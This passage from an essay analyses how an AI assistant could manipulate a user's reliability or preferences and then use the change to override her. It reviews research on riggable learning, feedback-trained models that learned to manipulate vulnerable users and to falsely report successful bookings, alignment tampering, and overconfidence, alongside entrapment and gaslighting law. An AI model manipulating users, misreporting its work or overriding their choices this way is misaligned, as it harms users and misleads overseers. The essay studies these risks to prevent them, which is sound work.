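where R is a goal and μ is a way the world might be. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because asking either one only reveals an answer that already existed.

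The operator's rule about Alice is riggable because the assistant can choose whose judgement counts by lowering p. Armstrong and colleagues show that such an agent may accept a loss on every goal it could end up with. In their example, a child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whatever its career, but still asks her because it would rather score 9 points as a banker than 1 as a doctor. Similarly, an assistant might make Alice unreliable, even though doing so is bad by both her standards and its own, if it then gets to decide.

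Such agents may also avoid gathering information. In one of the paper's simulations, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but the agent never asked them and pursued the banker's money. It credited itself with 4.9 points because its goal was still formally undecided, but it scored −0.1 on the correct goal. An assistant whose licence depends on Alice's unreliability would have a similar reason not to check whether she has recovered.

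An unriggable process can still be unsafe. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program for which a coin toss decides both which side it plays and which side it wants to win. Before the toss, the program can arrange to want its opponent to win instead. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is still one half, but now it only has to lose, which is much easier. An assistant might likewise change which of Alice's decisions it overrides without changing how many, and an auditor who only counted overrides would miss this.

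Armstrong and colleagues suggest using a counterfactual to make a process uninfluenceable. An agent told to follow whatever instruction is in an envelope an hour from now can write the instruction itself. If it must instead follow the instruction that would have been there had nobody turned it on, it gains nothing by writing its own. In Alice's case, the assistant would defer to what she would have decided if she had never used it. Carroll and colleagues include an objective of this kind among the eight they compare. Someone would have to estimate that decision, as with the counterfactual baseline, and the assistant might influence the estimate.

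Fixing the learning process in advance also has a drawback, because operators can't then correct a bad rule about whose judgement counts. Armstrong and colleagues think that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an operator who wants to be able to correct such a rule has to leave the system some room to influence the correction.

### Tests on language models

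All of this is theory. It shows when a system would have an incentive to complete the loop, but not whether real systems find the opportunity or act on it. The language-model experiments described here test parts of the argument, but none of them let a model gain control over a user's decisions by making her less reliable.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, often about a temptation such as drugs. Only 2% of users, whose profiles described them as gullible or overdependent, would reward the model for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage the behaviour in those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. Approval worked like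 a private benefit here, and the model used signs of vulnerability to decide whom to manipulate.

The researchers also read the reasoning that a trained model wrote before replying. The model almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and often treated deceiving users as acceptable for their ultimate benefit. Because training on approval produced reasoning that looks like concern, it is hard to distinguish a system that benefits privately from one that is sincerely overconfident. Williams and colleagues point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

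Attempts to remove the problem had mixed results. A model that had to book tickets with a faulty tool learned to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the false claims stopped, but the booking model learned to talk users out of booking.

A more recent experiment is closer to riggable learning. In *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), the researchers built a model that tended to give better answers when it used the word "AI". Another language model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers used those rankings for further training. The share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%.

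When two answers were otherwise similar, the ranking model ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time. Because a ranking records which answer is better but not why, training still rewarded the word along with the quality. Human raters' choices showed the same pattern. Milder versions of the procedure also amplified brand promotion, sexism and expressions of self-preservation.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked quality to the word, and the effect disappeared when the two kinds of answer were equally good. The experiment shows that a model's own outputs can bias what it learns about people's preferences, but not that ordinary models do this unprompted. A self-licensing loop also changes what a person wants, whereas the experiment changed only the record of what raters wanted.

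The evidence on overconfidence is more direct. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models that predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. The study inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed cases on. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

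Overconfidence didn't always lead to action. Mixtral 8x7B rated its own accuracy highest but was also among the most willing to hand cases over. A model's willingness to defer seems to be a separate trait from its confidence. The worked example leaves this trait out by assuming that the assistant always picks the option with the higher expected value. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) introduces a similar test for twelve models from six providers, which measures whether a model follows a user's instruction when it reports preferring the payoff from doing something else.

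Training can improve these decisions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to compare the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of asking, and it then made almost every choice correctly, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on. But this result depended on the researchers supplying an accuracy figure for each case. Without one, the model made up its own figures and its score fell to about 84%. Alice's assistant would need figures for both its own reliability and hers, and would have to detect whether its messages were making her less reliable.

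## May the party that caused a defect appeal to it?

Suppose the assistant is right that Alice's judgement about food has slipped and that she would be better off with the salad. Her sister could tell her so, and her doctor could say it more firmly. The same words seem out of place coming from the assistant that spent six weeks soothing her.

The assistant may have lost standing, which is the entitlement to invoke a reason against someone. A party can lose standing by causing the situation it complains of, even though the reason itself is as good as before. G. A. Cohen's lecture *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991) gives the well-known example of a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will be with its parents only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend of the family might give the same advice, but the kidnapper can't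 decently do so, because he is making the second premise true.

### Entrapment

In August 1951, Kalchinian, a government informer who still faced drug charges, met a man called Sherman at a doctor's office, where both were apparently seeking a cure for drug addiction. Kalchinian said the treatment wasn't helping him and asked Sherman for a supplier. Sherman refused, then dodged the question, hesitated, and finally gave in. He apparently went back to using drugs too. Kalchinian then told federal agents that he had found them a seller, and Sherman got ten years in prison.

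In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), all the U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that Sherman had been entrapped and that his conviction couldn't stand. The case has most of the parts of a self-licensing loop. A government informer changed what Sherman was willing to do, prosecutors classified him as a drug dealer, and a criminal statute allowed the government to imprison him.

The agent in charge admitted that he had never bothered to ask how Kalchinian approached Sherman, but the Court held that the government could not use an informer and then plead ignorance of his methods. A company is in a similar position if its safety team overrides Alice without having read the product team's soothing messages. The prosecutors also pointed to Sherman's two earlier drug convictions, but these were five and nine years old, and the Court didn't think they showed that he was ready to sell when Kalchinian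 found him. Alice's old liking for burgers is equally poor evidence that she would have ordered one without those messages.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) deals with a longer campaign. Two government agencies, using five invented organisations and a fake pen pal, wrote to a Nebraska farmer for 26 months until he ordered child pornography by post. The majority accepted that he was disposed to break the law by the time he placed the order, but reversed his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that this disposition was independent of the government's attention. They had to show that he was already disposed to break the law before the government first approached him.

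This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever did the influencing, which matters a great deal when nobody can trace the cause of one person's change of mind. In the hypothetical trial of the soothing assistant, the chance that it had changed Alice was between 40% and 100%. Alice would often fail if she had to prove that it changed her, but the operator would fail even more often if it had to prove the opposite, including in some cases where the soothing had made no difference. Criminal courts accept such errors because a wrongful conviction is so serious. A cancelled dinner is less serious, so a lower standard of proof might be reasonable, but the operator should still carry the burden because it ran the assistant and holds the logs.

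The justices disagreed about why entrapment is a defence. The majority in *Sherman* reasoned that Congress can't have wanted officials to enforce its laws by tempting innocent people to break them. Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by three colleagues, called this a fiction, since Sherman had done exactly what the statute forbids. He thought courts should refuse to convict because they can't approve of the government's methods. Frankfurter's explanation is more useful for a self-licensing loop, because it doesn't require anyone to pretend that Alice's judgement is fine.

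Some legal theorists also object that entrapment is incoherent. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi argue that the best version of this objection is that the officers who entrap someone pursue contrary ends at the same time. An operator does much the same if it rewards its assistant both for calming Alice's worries about food and for stopping her when she acts as if she had no such worries.

The entrapment defense is weak in practice. According to Hodgen (2022), defendants rarely raise it in cases where it fits, and judges and juries almost always reject it when they do. Police may also offer an opportunity to someone who is ready to take it, so by analogy a food app that merely lists burgers hasn't entrapped anybody. The analogy is imperfect because the assistant can say that the salad is good for Alice, while prison is bad for Sherman.

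### Gaslighting

A person can also claim to be caring for someone while undermining her. In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, Gregory marries Paula and secretly searches their attic for her murdered aunt's jewels. When he lights the attic lamps, the gaslights in the rest of the house dim, and he tells Paula she is imagining it. He also hides things and blames her for losing them, until she begins to believe she is going mad. As the Illinois Coalition Against Domestic Violence's *Will You Light the Gas, Please?* explains, the story exploits the threat of institutionalisation that women faced in the Victorian era. With Paula in an asylum, Gregory could search the house undisturbed.

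This is a deliberate self-licensing loop, and Gregory nearly completes it. A detective stops him by confirming that the lights do dim. Near the end, Gregory is tied to a chair and begs Paula to cut him free, and she replies that she could have helped him if she weren't mad.

Philosophers disagree about what is central to gaslighting. For Kate Abramson, according to World of Books' *On Gaslighting by Kate Abramson*, it is the gaslighter's aim of making his target experience herself as incapable. *Epistemic Dimensions of Gaslighting* (2020) puts more weight on the victim's reasons for believing him. She trusts both herself and her gaslighter, so when he challenges her judgement, two people she considers reliable disagree about whether she is reliable. In *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, Kirk-Giannini describes the wife's choice in the 1938 play on which the film is based. She must either believe her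 husband and conclude that something is wrong with her, or stop trusting him.

Alice could face the same choice. She trusts the assistant about her health, and it tells her that she is no longer fit to decide what to eat. Unlike an ordinary wrongdoer, a gaslighter can avoid answering the victim's complaint because he has already given her and everyone else a reason to discount it. In the same way, the assistant can treat Alice's anger about the cancelled order as evidence that she is unfit to decide.

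Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, allows that a gaslighter may not always be aware of how far he is dominating his victim, so the comparison is relevant to loops that nobody planned. But Bagnoli also considers the victim's acquiescence a necessary part of gaslighting, and a self-licensing loop can work without it. Alice can keep insisting that she is perfectly sane about burgers, because the loop requires only that the operator's classifier label her otherwise.

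### Profiting from a wrong

The most general form of the argument comes from inheritance law. Francis Palmer, a farmer in New York, had left most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. In 1882 Elmer, who was 16, poisoned him. According to the statement of facts reproduced in City Tech OpenLab's *Riggs v. Palmer* (2024), Elmer wanted to get the property soon and to stop his grandfather from revoking the gift, which Palmer had shown some intention of doing. Elmer killed his grandfather while the will was still in his favour, without changing what his grandfather wanted.

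Palmer's daughters sued. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, Judge Robert Earl admitted in 1889 that the statutes, read literally, gave Elmer the estate, because the will was valid and its author was dead. The majority still refused to let him inherit, reasoning that all laws are subject to certain old maxims, including that no one may "take advantage of his own wrong". An operator that applies a rule about poor judgement to Alice, whose judgement really is poor, is relying on the letter of its rule as Elmer relied on the letter of the statutes.

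Earl said that the ruling took nothing from Elmer that he already owned and only stopped him from gaining by his crime. Judge Gray, dissenting, thought that the court was adding to Elmer's punishment and writing a new will for a dead man, although the legislature had settled how people make and revoke wills. Most American courts at first shared Gray's worry about judges overreaching. Operators would have a similar problem if their staff could ignore a rule whenever the staff disliked how its conditions came to be met. Operators can avoid most of this problem by writing the exception into the rule in advance, so that no one may invoke a user's poor judgement if the operator's own system helped to cause it.

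The maxim can apply to an operator that profits from a change it never planned. In *Van Alstyne v. Tuffy*, a New York case from 1918, the judge found no evidence that Tuffy had committed murder to get the disputed real estate, and did not think the plaintiffs needed to prove that motive. But the maxim does require a wrong, and if the assistant's reassurances were honest and reasonable, it is hard to say what wrong the operator would be profiting from. The entrapment cases help more here, because the result in *Jacobson* depended on whether the government had produced the disposition, and the prosecutors lost without anyone showing that each letter was wrongful.

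### Consent that a wrongdoer produced

The same reasoning applies when the influencer wants to rely on the new preference. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) asks when consent loses its force. Enoch distinguishes two kinds of autonomy: living by your own deep commitments, and having the last word about your life, which Enoch calls sovereignty. Enoch argues that a preference shaped by an injustice against the person falls short on the first kind, even if she now endorses it.

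In one example, a music lover comes to prefer a career in philosophy because someone lied to her about her prospects as a musician. If she then lets you take her instruments, her consent may not have its full force. Enoch thinks this is true whether or not you were the liar, although someone who didn't know about the lie may have an excuse that the liar lacks. By the same argument, an operator whose assistant misled Alice into contentment can't answer her family's complaints by pointing out that she is happy.

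The injustice also has to shape the preference in the right way. Enoch imagines a kidnapper who locks someone in a room with a piano for years. If the captive learns to love playing, the love is still her own, because the wrongness of the kidnapping didn't shape it.

But Enoch accepts that if a preference isn't fully autonomous, the usual autonomy-based reason against interfering with it weakens, perhaps to nothing. Suppose that Aesop steals the fox's grapes and the fox decides that he never liked grapes. On Enoch's account, the fox's new preference is less protected, with no exception for when Aesop is the one who wants to interfere. A system could therefore weaken the protection of Alice's choices by wronging her.

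Enoch limits when a lack of autonomy can justify overriding someone. Lacking autonomy isn't itself a reason for others to interfere, interference often goes badly, and outsiders may misjudge where a preference came from. Overriding someone still offends against her sovereignty, though Enoch leaves how much this matters for later work. Standing adds a limit that Enoch's account lacks. Even if Alice's wish deserves less protection than it did in January, the party that caused the change may be barred from taking advantage of it.

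Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, raises two objections to Enoch. The first is a counterexample in which a gay man who prizes self-sufficiency joins an activist group only because he can't defeat homophobia alone, and over time comes to value working with others for its own sake. Oppression produced this preference, yet it seems to be entirely his own. The second objection is that Enoch's account risks being circular. If a society gives people exactly the preferences it then satisfies, whether it is unjust depends partly on whether those preferences are suspect, which in turn depends on whether the society is unjust.

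An assistant that gets Alice to want whatever it sells is a small version of that society. The circularity is easier to avoid in her case, because an auditor can often identify a wrong without judging her later preferences. If the assistant told her something false about blood pressure, that was wrong whatever she ended up wanting. The objection is stronger when every message was accurate and only the overall direction is troubling.

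In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew proposes looking at how the pressure worked and how much room it left for free agency. In one example, Holt has a child only because of unjust pressure from society and a partner, but looking after the child changes how Holt sees being a parent. Pettigrew thinks Holt's consent to a second child would be fully effective. By contrast, someone may agree to risky surgery because everything around her has taught her that a life without work is worthless. She has room to choose but lacks access to other ways of thinking. Six weeks of hearing that one meal makes no difference looks more like the surgery case. If the assistant had got Alice to pay close attention to what she ate, and she had decided that burgers were worth it, her preference would have a much better claim to respect, even if the assistant had pushed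 her into it.

### The duty to repair

Causing harm normally gives people extra duties towards the person they harmed. A driver who hits a cyclist has more reason than a passer-by to stop, call an ambulance and pay the hospital bill. The argument so far for silencing the party at fault is therefore incomplete.

Suppose a man with type 1 diabetes comes to believe he has cured himself, a chatbot agrees with him for weeks, and he then tells it to cancel his insulin deliveries. It would be badly wrong for the chatbot to obey on the ground that it helped cause the delusion and so has no right to mention it. If a system that lost the right to cite a delusion also had to do whatever the person wanted, the systems that did the most damage would have to be the most obedient.

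This is a strong objection, and together with the earlier argument it produces a dilemma. If the influencer must defer to the preferences it created, it can profit by satisfying them. If it may override them, it can profit by calling them defective. Let g₀ be what an operator gains by leaving Alice's preferences alone, g_D what it gains by changing them and then deferring to her, and g_O what it gains by changing them and then overriding her. An operator that can choose between deferring and overriding afterwards has a reason to change her whenever

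max(g_D, g_O) > g₀

Suppose the operator earns £1 when a user orders the salad, £3 when she orders a burger, and £2 when the assistant substitutes a meal of its own. If the assistant must always defer to her, the operator gains by changing her preference from the salad to the burger, because it earns £3 instead of £1. If the assistant must override the changed preference, the operator still gains, because it earns £2. The incentive disappears only if the operator can't earn more than £1 after changing her preference, whether the assistant defers or overrides.

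That is close to what Earl's ruling did to Elmer, and an operator could do the same by giving up any extra commission it earned through preferences its assistant had changed. Money is easier to give up than the attention, data or control over later purchases that an operator may also gain. A model in training responds to whatever its designers reward, so they would also have to remove any reward it gained through changing preferences.

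### Repair without control

One proposed solution is that a party that causes a defect loses the power to impose an outcome but keeps the duty to repair. The driver has to pay for the cyclist's treatment, but she doesn't get to choose the operation. The table lists ways an assistant might respond to Alice, roughly from least to most imposing.

| Response | In Alice's case | What she can still do |
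|---|---|---|
| Disclose the influence | Show her the reassuring messages and say that they may have affected her | Order the burger, knowing more |
| Stop the influence | Quit reassuring her about food | Order the burger |
| Restore options | List the salads it had stopped suggesting | Order the burger or something else |
| Refer her to someone else | Suggest that she talk to her doctor | Ignore the suggestion |
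| Refuse to assist | Decline to place the order | Order it herself |
| Act against the choice | Cancel an order she has placed | Complain |

The proposal would allow everything except the last response. Enoch's discussion gives some support for drawing the line there. We often have reason to help a friend with a project we think unwise, because it's his life, but that reason is weaker if an injustice against him produced the project. Enoch finds it less clear that our reason not to interfere with him is weaker too. An assistant that has misled Alice can therefore justify declining to help her act on the result more easily than it can justify stopping her.

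Disclosure should normally come first, because it might settle the matter. Enoch allows that people can make a defective preference their own, perhaps by understanding what was wrong with it and then endorsing it anyway. If Alice reads the messages and still wants the burger, the assistant has lost its best argument for refusing. But Enoch also requires that her reasons for endorsing the preference not suffer from the same defect, and a woman who has spent six weeks learning not to worry may read the messages and not worry about them. A referral to someone who played no part in the soothing helps with this, but a referral to the operator's own paid coaching service gives the operator another way to profit.

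### When refusing decides the outcome

A refusal counts as an override unless someone else can easily do what Alice asked. Suppose the assistant has handled her shopping for two years and she no longer has an account with any restaurant. If it declines to order her burger, she goes without, much as if it had cancelled the meal.

The assistant may also have caused her dependence. If so, by refusing it would be using one effect of its influence to enforce its view of another, so it must restore her options first. The assistant could give her the restaurant's number, or pass the order on without comment. If it can't offer her a reasonable alternative, it shouldn't refuse.

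### Emergencies

The man with diabetes is a harder case. If his insulin deliveries stop, he could die within days of running out. The chatbot could leave the next delivery in place, but this would go against his stated choice, which the proposal as it stands forbids. That seems wrong, because someone who pushes a man into a river may still pull him out, even if the man shouts to be left alone.

A better test is whether a stranger with the same information would be allowed to do the same thing. A pharmacist who had never met this man could reasonably hold the cancellation for a day while trying to reach him or his doctor. The danger justifies the hold, not the defect, so the chatbot may do the same despite its part in the delusion. A stranger wouldn't be allowed to cancel Alice's burger, so her assistant isn't either.

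A stranger test isn't enough, because a system that gains from emergencies could cause them. The chatbot's intervention should last only until somebody else can take over, and its operator shouldn't profit from it. The chatbot should also tell whoever takes over what it had been saying to the man, because his doctor needs to know that it contributed to the delusion. This exception complicates the rule, and someone still has to decide what counts as an emergency, which is awkward if the operator is judging its own conduct.

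### Undoing the change

Trying to repair the defect can also repeat it. If the assistant tried to undo six weeks of soothing with six weeks of warnings, it would again be steering Alice towards a result it had picked. Enoch notes that if someone improves a person's preferences by unjust means, those preferences still aren't fully autonomous. If the assistant frightened Alice back to salad, her new wish for salad would be as open to challenge as her wish for a burger, and the operator could later cite that defect too.

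Correcting a false belief is less of a problem. The assistant can tell her once, plainly, that what it said about blood pressure was wrong, and where she can check. This gives her back some of what Pettigrew thinks people need to choose freely, and it doesn't require the assistant to care which dinner she picks. The man with diabetes needs the same correction, though he may well not believe a chatbot that has just contradicted itself.

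A retraction won't help if Alice's taste has changed, because she may know all the facts and still enjoy burgers in a way she didn't in January. Any message meant to reverse that would be another attempt to change what she wants. When the Supreme Court reversed Sherman's conviction, it ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but it didn't require Kalchinian to persuade Sherman to stop using drugs. Alice's assistant can admit what it did and stop doing it. If she wants help going back to how she used to eat, she can ask for it, preferably from someone else.

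## Does holding the system to earlier judgements break the loop?

One way to stop a self-licensing loop is to judge Alice's later choices by what she said before the system influenced her. Even if an assistant changes what she wants on a Friday in March, it can't change what she told it in January. An instruction about how others should treat one's later choices is called a pre-commitment. In the best-known example, from Homer, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any pleas to release him.

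### Self-binding directives

Psychiatry has a modern version, the self-binding directive, in which someone with a recurring mental illness authorises treatment that they expect to refuse during a crisis. They can revoke an ordinary advance directive at any time, but *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that they can't revoke a self-binding one in the circumstances it covers.

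The Netherlands is one of very few countries whose law provides for such directives. Under the Dutch act on compulsory mental health care, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, a person aged 16 or over writes the directive with the clinician responsible for their care. It has to state:

- when compulsory care should begin
- what care the person accepts, and for how long at most
- when that care must end
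- how long the directive is valid
- which relatives or friends to contact

An independent doctor or other approved expert must confirm that the person can judge their own interests in the matter. The person, the clinician and the medical director then sign the directive, and changing or revoking it takes the same steps.

The clinician can't put the directive into effect alone. A psychiatrist who is independent of the care provider and hasn't treated the person for at least a year has to examine them. A prosecutor then applies to a judge, who should rule within three working days. The judge must also find that the person's behaviour is leading to serious harm and that nothing less intrusive would work. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) report in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that the whole procedure can take more than four weeks, although a crisis can develop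 within days.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a British survey that asked 932 people with the condition whether an advance plan should hold even if they disagreed with it while ill. About 77% said yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no. The paper also analysed written reasons from 565 people. Among the supporters in this group, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." But 26 of the group's 65 opponents said their thinking when unwell was still valid.

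The 77% may be too high. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and the question began with the claim that some people think such a statement is a good idea. But a third of those who gave reasons had experienced compulsory detention, so many of them knew what they would be agreeing to.

Their support also depends on circumstances that don't hold in Alice's case. Patients don't normally suspect the psychiatrist of causing the mania, whereas Alice's assistant may cause the lapse that her directive was meant to prevent. A patient also recovers from mania and can then tell the clinicians whether they did the right thing, but Alice may never return to her January view.

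### Which self has authority?

Philosophers have argued about this problem most in connection with dementia, where the earlier self doesn't come back. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems delighted with her days of painting and peanut butter sandwiches. He imagines that, before she became ill, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed Alzheimer's. If she then caught a treatable infection, her doctors would have to decide whether they should let her die of it.

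Dworkin thinks Margo's earlier decision has authority because we care not only about how our lives feel, but also about whether they go well by our own convictions and make sense as a whole. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so he thinks her last one stands.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who had earlier criticised Ulysses contracts in psychiatry, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argues that people who sign such documents often know little about what dementia will be like for them, and that many care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin supposes. It is also hard to see how letting a contented woman die could be good for her. Dresser would give much more weight to the patient's present interests.

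Neither Dresser nor Dworkin gives Alice's assistant much support. Dresser would look at Alice's current wish for a burger. Dworkin gives Margo's earlier decision authority because she has lost the capacity to make a new one, and Alice hasn't. But if an operator classifies Alice's wish as a lapse in judgement, it treats her as if she had lost that capacity too. The classification therefore determines whether her earlier decision or her current wish has authority, and in a loop the system's own influence produces the classification.

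A competent person may still want to bind their later self. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

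One objection is that the young man called his later self corrupt before he knew what that self would learn. The older man may have watched a neighbour's reform go badly and come up with a better plan for helping the peasants.

His wife is at least credible when she holds him to his word, because she presumably loses a fortune by doing so. An assistant that refuses Alice's burger order and gives up the commission is credible in the same way, but an assistant that cancels the burger and sells her something else is not.

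### Turning the choice into an objective

Anyone who trains an AI system to serve a person over time has to settle the same question in mathematical form. Let r_t(θ) be the value that someone in cognitive state θ places on what happens at step t. Three of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare then look like this, with the system choosing the policy that makes the expected total as large as possible:

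- Initial reward: E[ Σ_t r_t(θ₀) ]
- Real-time reward: E[ Σ_t r_t(θ_t) ]
- Natural-shifts reward: E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · r_t(θ) ]

Initial reward evaluates every step by the person's standards at the start, θ₀. Real-time reward uses their standards at each moment, θ_t. Natural-shifts reward uses the standards they would probably have had by then if the system had followed the inaction policy, π_noop.

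Real-time reward gives a system an incentive to change people. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. The scores for three theories add up to +100, so a system that plans far enough ahead will convert him.

Under initial reward, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would score badly at every step. But if he was already one when the designers measured his preferences, the system would keep showing him the theories. If he later happened to stop believing them, it would draw him back in, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Measuring his preferences again periodically may not help, because if he still believes the theories, he will ask for more of them.

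A system that maximizes initial reward can also push people away from the preferences that reward is supposed to protect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant motivates him to, because that leads to the best outcome by his present standards. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each further step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only his earlier scores.

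This completes a self-licensing loop. The assistant's encouragement produced Derek's dislike of being a poet, and a rule that later preferences don't count lets the assistant ignore that dislike. Holding a system to a person's earlier wishes can therefore create a loop as well as prevent one.

Natural-shifts reward doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant he would have kept wanting to be a poet, so P(θ_t = θ₀ | π_noop) is 1 and the formula reduces to initial reward.

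It can also override someone who changed her mind entirely on her own. In the made-up trial of the soothing assistant, 18% of the people with the plain version switched to burgers within six weeks. We can treat the plain version as inaction and assume that everyone values the meal they prefer at 1 and the other at 0. If the company knows only the group figures, a salad scores 0.82 for any given user and a burger scores 0.18. The system should then order salad for everyone, including the 18% who switched to burgers on their own.

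Carroll and colleagues compare five other objectives.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | The person at the end | The system can shape the final verdict |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they would have changed | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
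| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

They conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be much use. Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

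They also acknowledge that their framework can't directly express what philosophers call meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about how their preferences change. Alice might not care much whether she eats burgers next year but strongly object to an assistant talking her into them. She could add to her January instruction, "And don't try to change my mind about this." The instruction would then forbid the influence as well as the burger, and the operator could check the assistant's messages to see whether it complied.

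### Fixing who decides

Each of these objectives specifies whose wishes the system should satisfy. An operator can instead let Alice want whatever she likes and set fixed conditions for when the system may overrule her.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way of doing this. Their counterfactual method takes a learning process that a system can influence and makes it depend on a default policy, π₀, which the designers choose in advance. For each way the world might be, μ, the chance that R is the right goal is

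P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

where h is a possible history. In words, the system should pursue the goal it would have learned if it had followed the default policy.

In the career example, the child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which parent it asks. If the default policy is to ask the father, the right career is whatever he would say. The child can still ask the mother, but her answer counts only as evidence of what he would say, so the child can no longer choose banking by asking her. But the designers' choice of default matters a great deal, since a different one could have made the child a banker.

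In the worked example, the assistant obtained its licence by lowering Alice's reliability from 0.9 to 0.55, below the rule's threshold of 0.6. Now suppose the rule uses the reliability she would have had without the assistant. The assistant can't change that figure from 0.9, so it never gets the licence. If it confuses her anyway, it still has to ask her, and she gives worse answers. The table shows how much each kind of assistant expects to gain or lose by lowering her reliability.

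| Assistant | Rule uses her present reliability | Rule uses her baseline reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, values only Alice's good | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Accurate, with a private benefit of 1 | +0.12 | −0.42 |
| Overconfident (q = 0.95), values only Alice's good | +0.05 | −0.35 |

Under the baseline rule, an assistant with private benefit b loses 0.35 + 0.07b by confusing her, so a larger benefit increases the loss.

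Holding the assistant to Alice's earlier judgements stops it from gaining by changing what she wants and then citing the change to override her. It can still gain by persuading her to approve its swaps, so she may need other protection against persuasion.

The operator also has to choose between Alice's earlier state and the counterfactual one, meaning the state she would be in now without the assistant. Suppose a concussion lowers her reliability to 0.3. Asking her is now worth −0.1 to her, while overriding her is worth 0.2. Under a rule fixed at her January reliability, the assistant would keep asking her, which would leave her 0.3 worse off than overriding her. The counterfactual rule would permit the override, because she would have had the concussion without the assistant too.

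But somebody then has to estimate how reliable Alice would have been. Her estimate could be almost 0.3 too low without the licence being granted by mistake, but for someone whose true baseline is 0.62, an estimate 0.03 too low would be enough to cause that mistake.

A fixed baseline also ignores what people learn. If a user starts with a reliability of 0.5 and the assistant teaches her enough about nutrition to raise it to 0.8, asking her is worth 0.4 and overriding her only 0.2, yet the rule still permits overrides. The operator could permit overrides only when both her baseline and her present reliability are below 0.6. An assistant with a private benefit of 1 would then lose 0.24 per decision by teaching her, so the operator would have to check whether it had stopped explaining things.

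### When the earlier judgement isn't clean

All of this assumes that Alice's January instruction was her own. If she had already used the assistant for a year by then, it might have talked her into giving that instruction.

Patients and clinicians have a similar worry. Scholten and colleagues compared studies from Germany, the Netherlands and the UK and found that people with a stake in self-binding directives worried that relatives or professionals would pressure the patient while she was writing the directive. They seldom raised the objections common in the philosophical literature, such as that the earlier and later patient may not be the same person.

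A doctor's certificate may not reveal that a patient was pressured, because it covers her capacity to judge her interests, and a capable person can still give in to pressure. Scholten and colleagues suggest involving someone the patient trusts or a neutral person, such as a peer support worker. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) draws on 21 Dutch interviews. In one, a psychologist described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner and clinicians could check each other's influence on her directive.

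The simplest safeguard is for the user to write her directive before she first uses the AI assistant. If the operator measures her reliability, it should record a baseline then too. But people often don't know what they need protection from until something has gone wrong. One patient told van Melle and colleagues that she could add more to her directive each time she became ill. Users should therefore be able to write directives later, if they do so away from the assistant and someone else confirms them. If the assistant proposed the directive, the operator should keep the conversation that led to it and shouldn't treat the directive as permission to override the user.

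### When people change their minds

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that held him to his initial standards would encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them, and his later view should take priority.

An expiry date limits the damage. Dutch directives must have one, and Alice's could run for three months. Renewal needs the same safeguards as the original directive, since otherwise the assistant could wait for the expiry date and suggest new wording.

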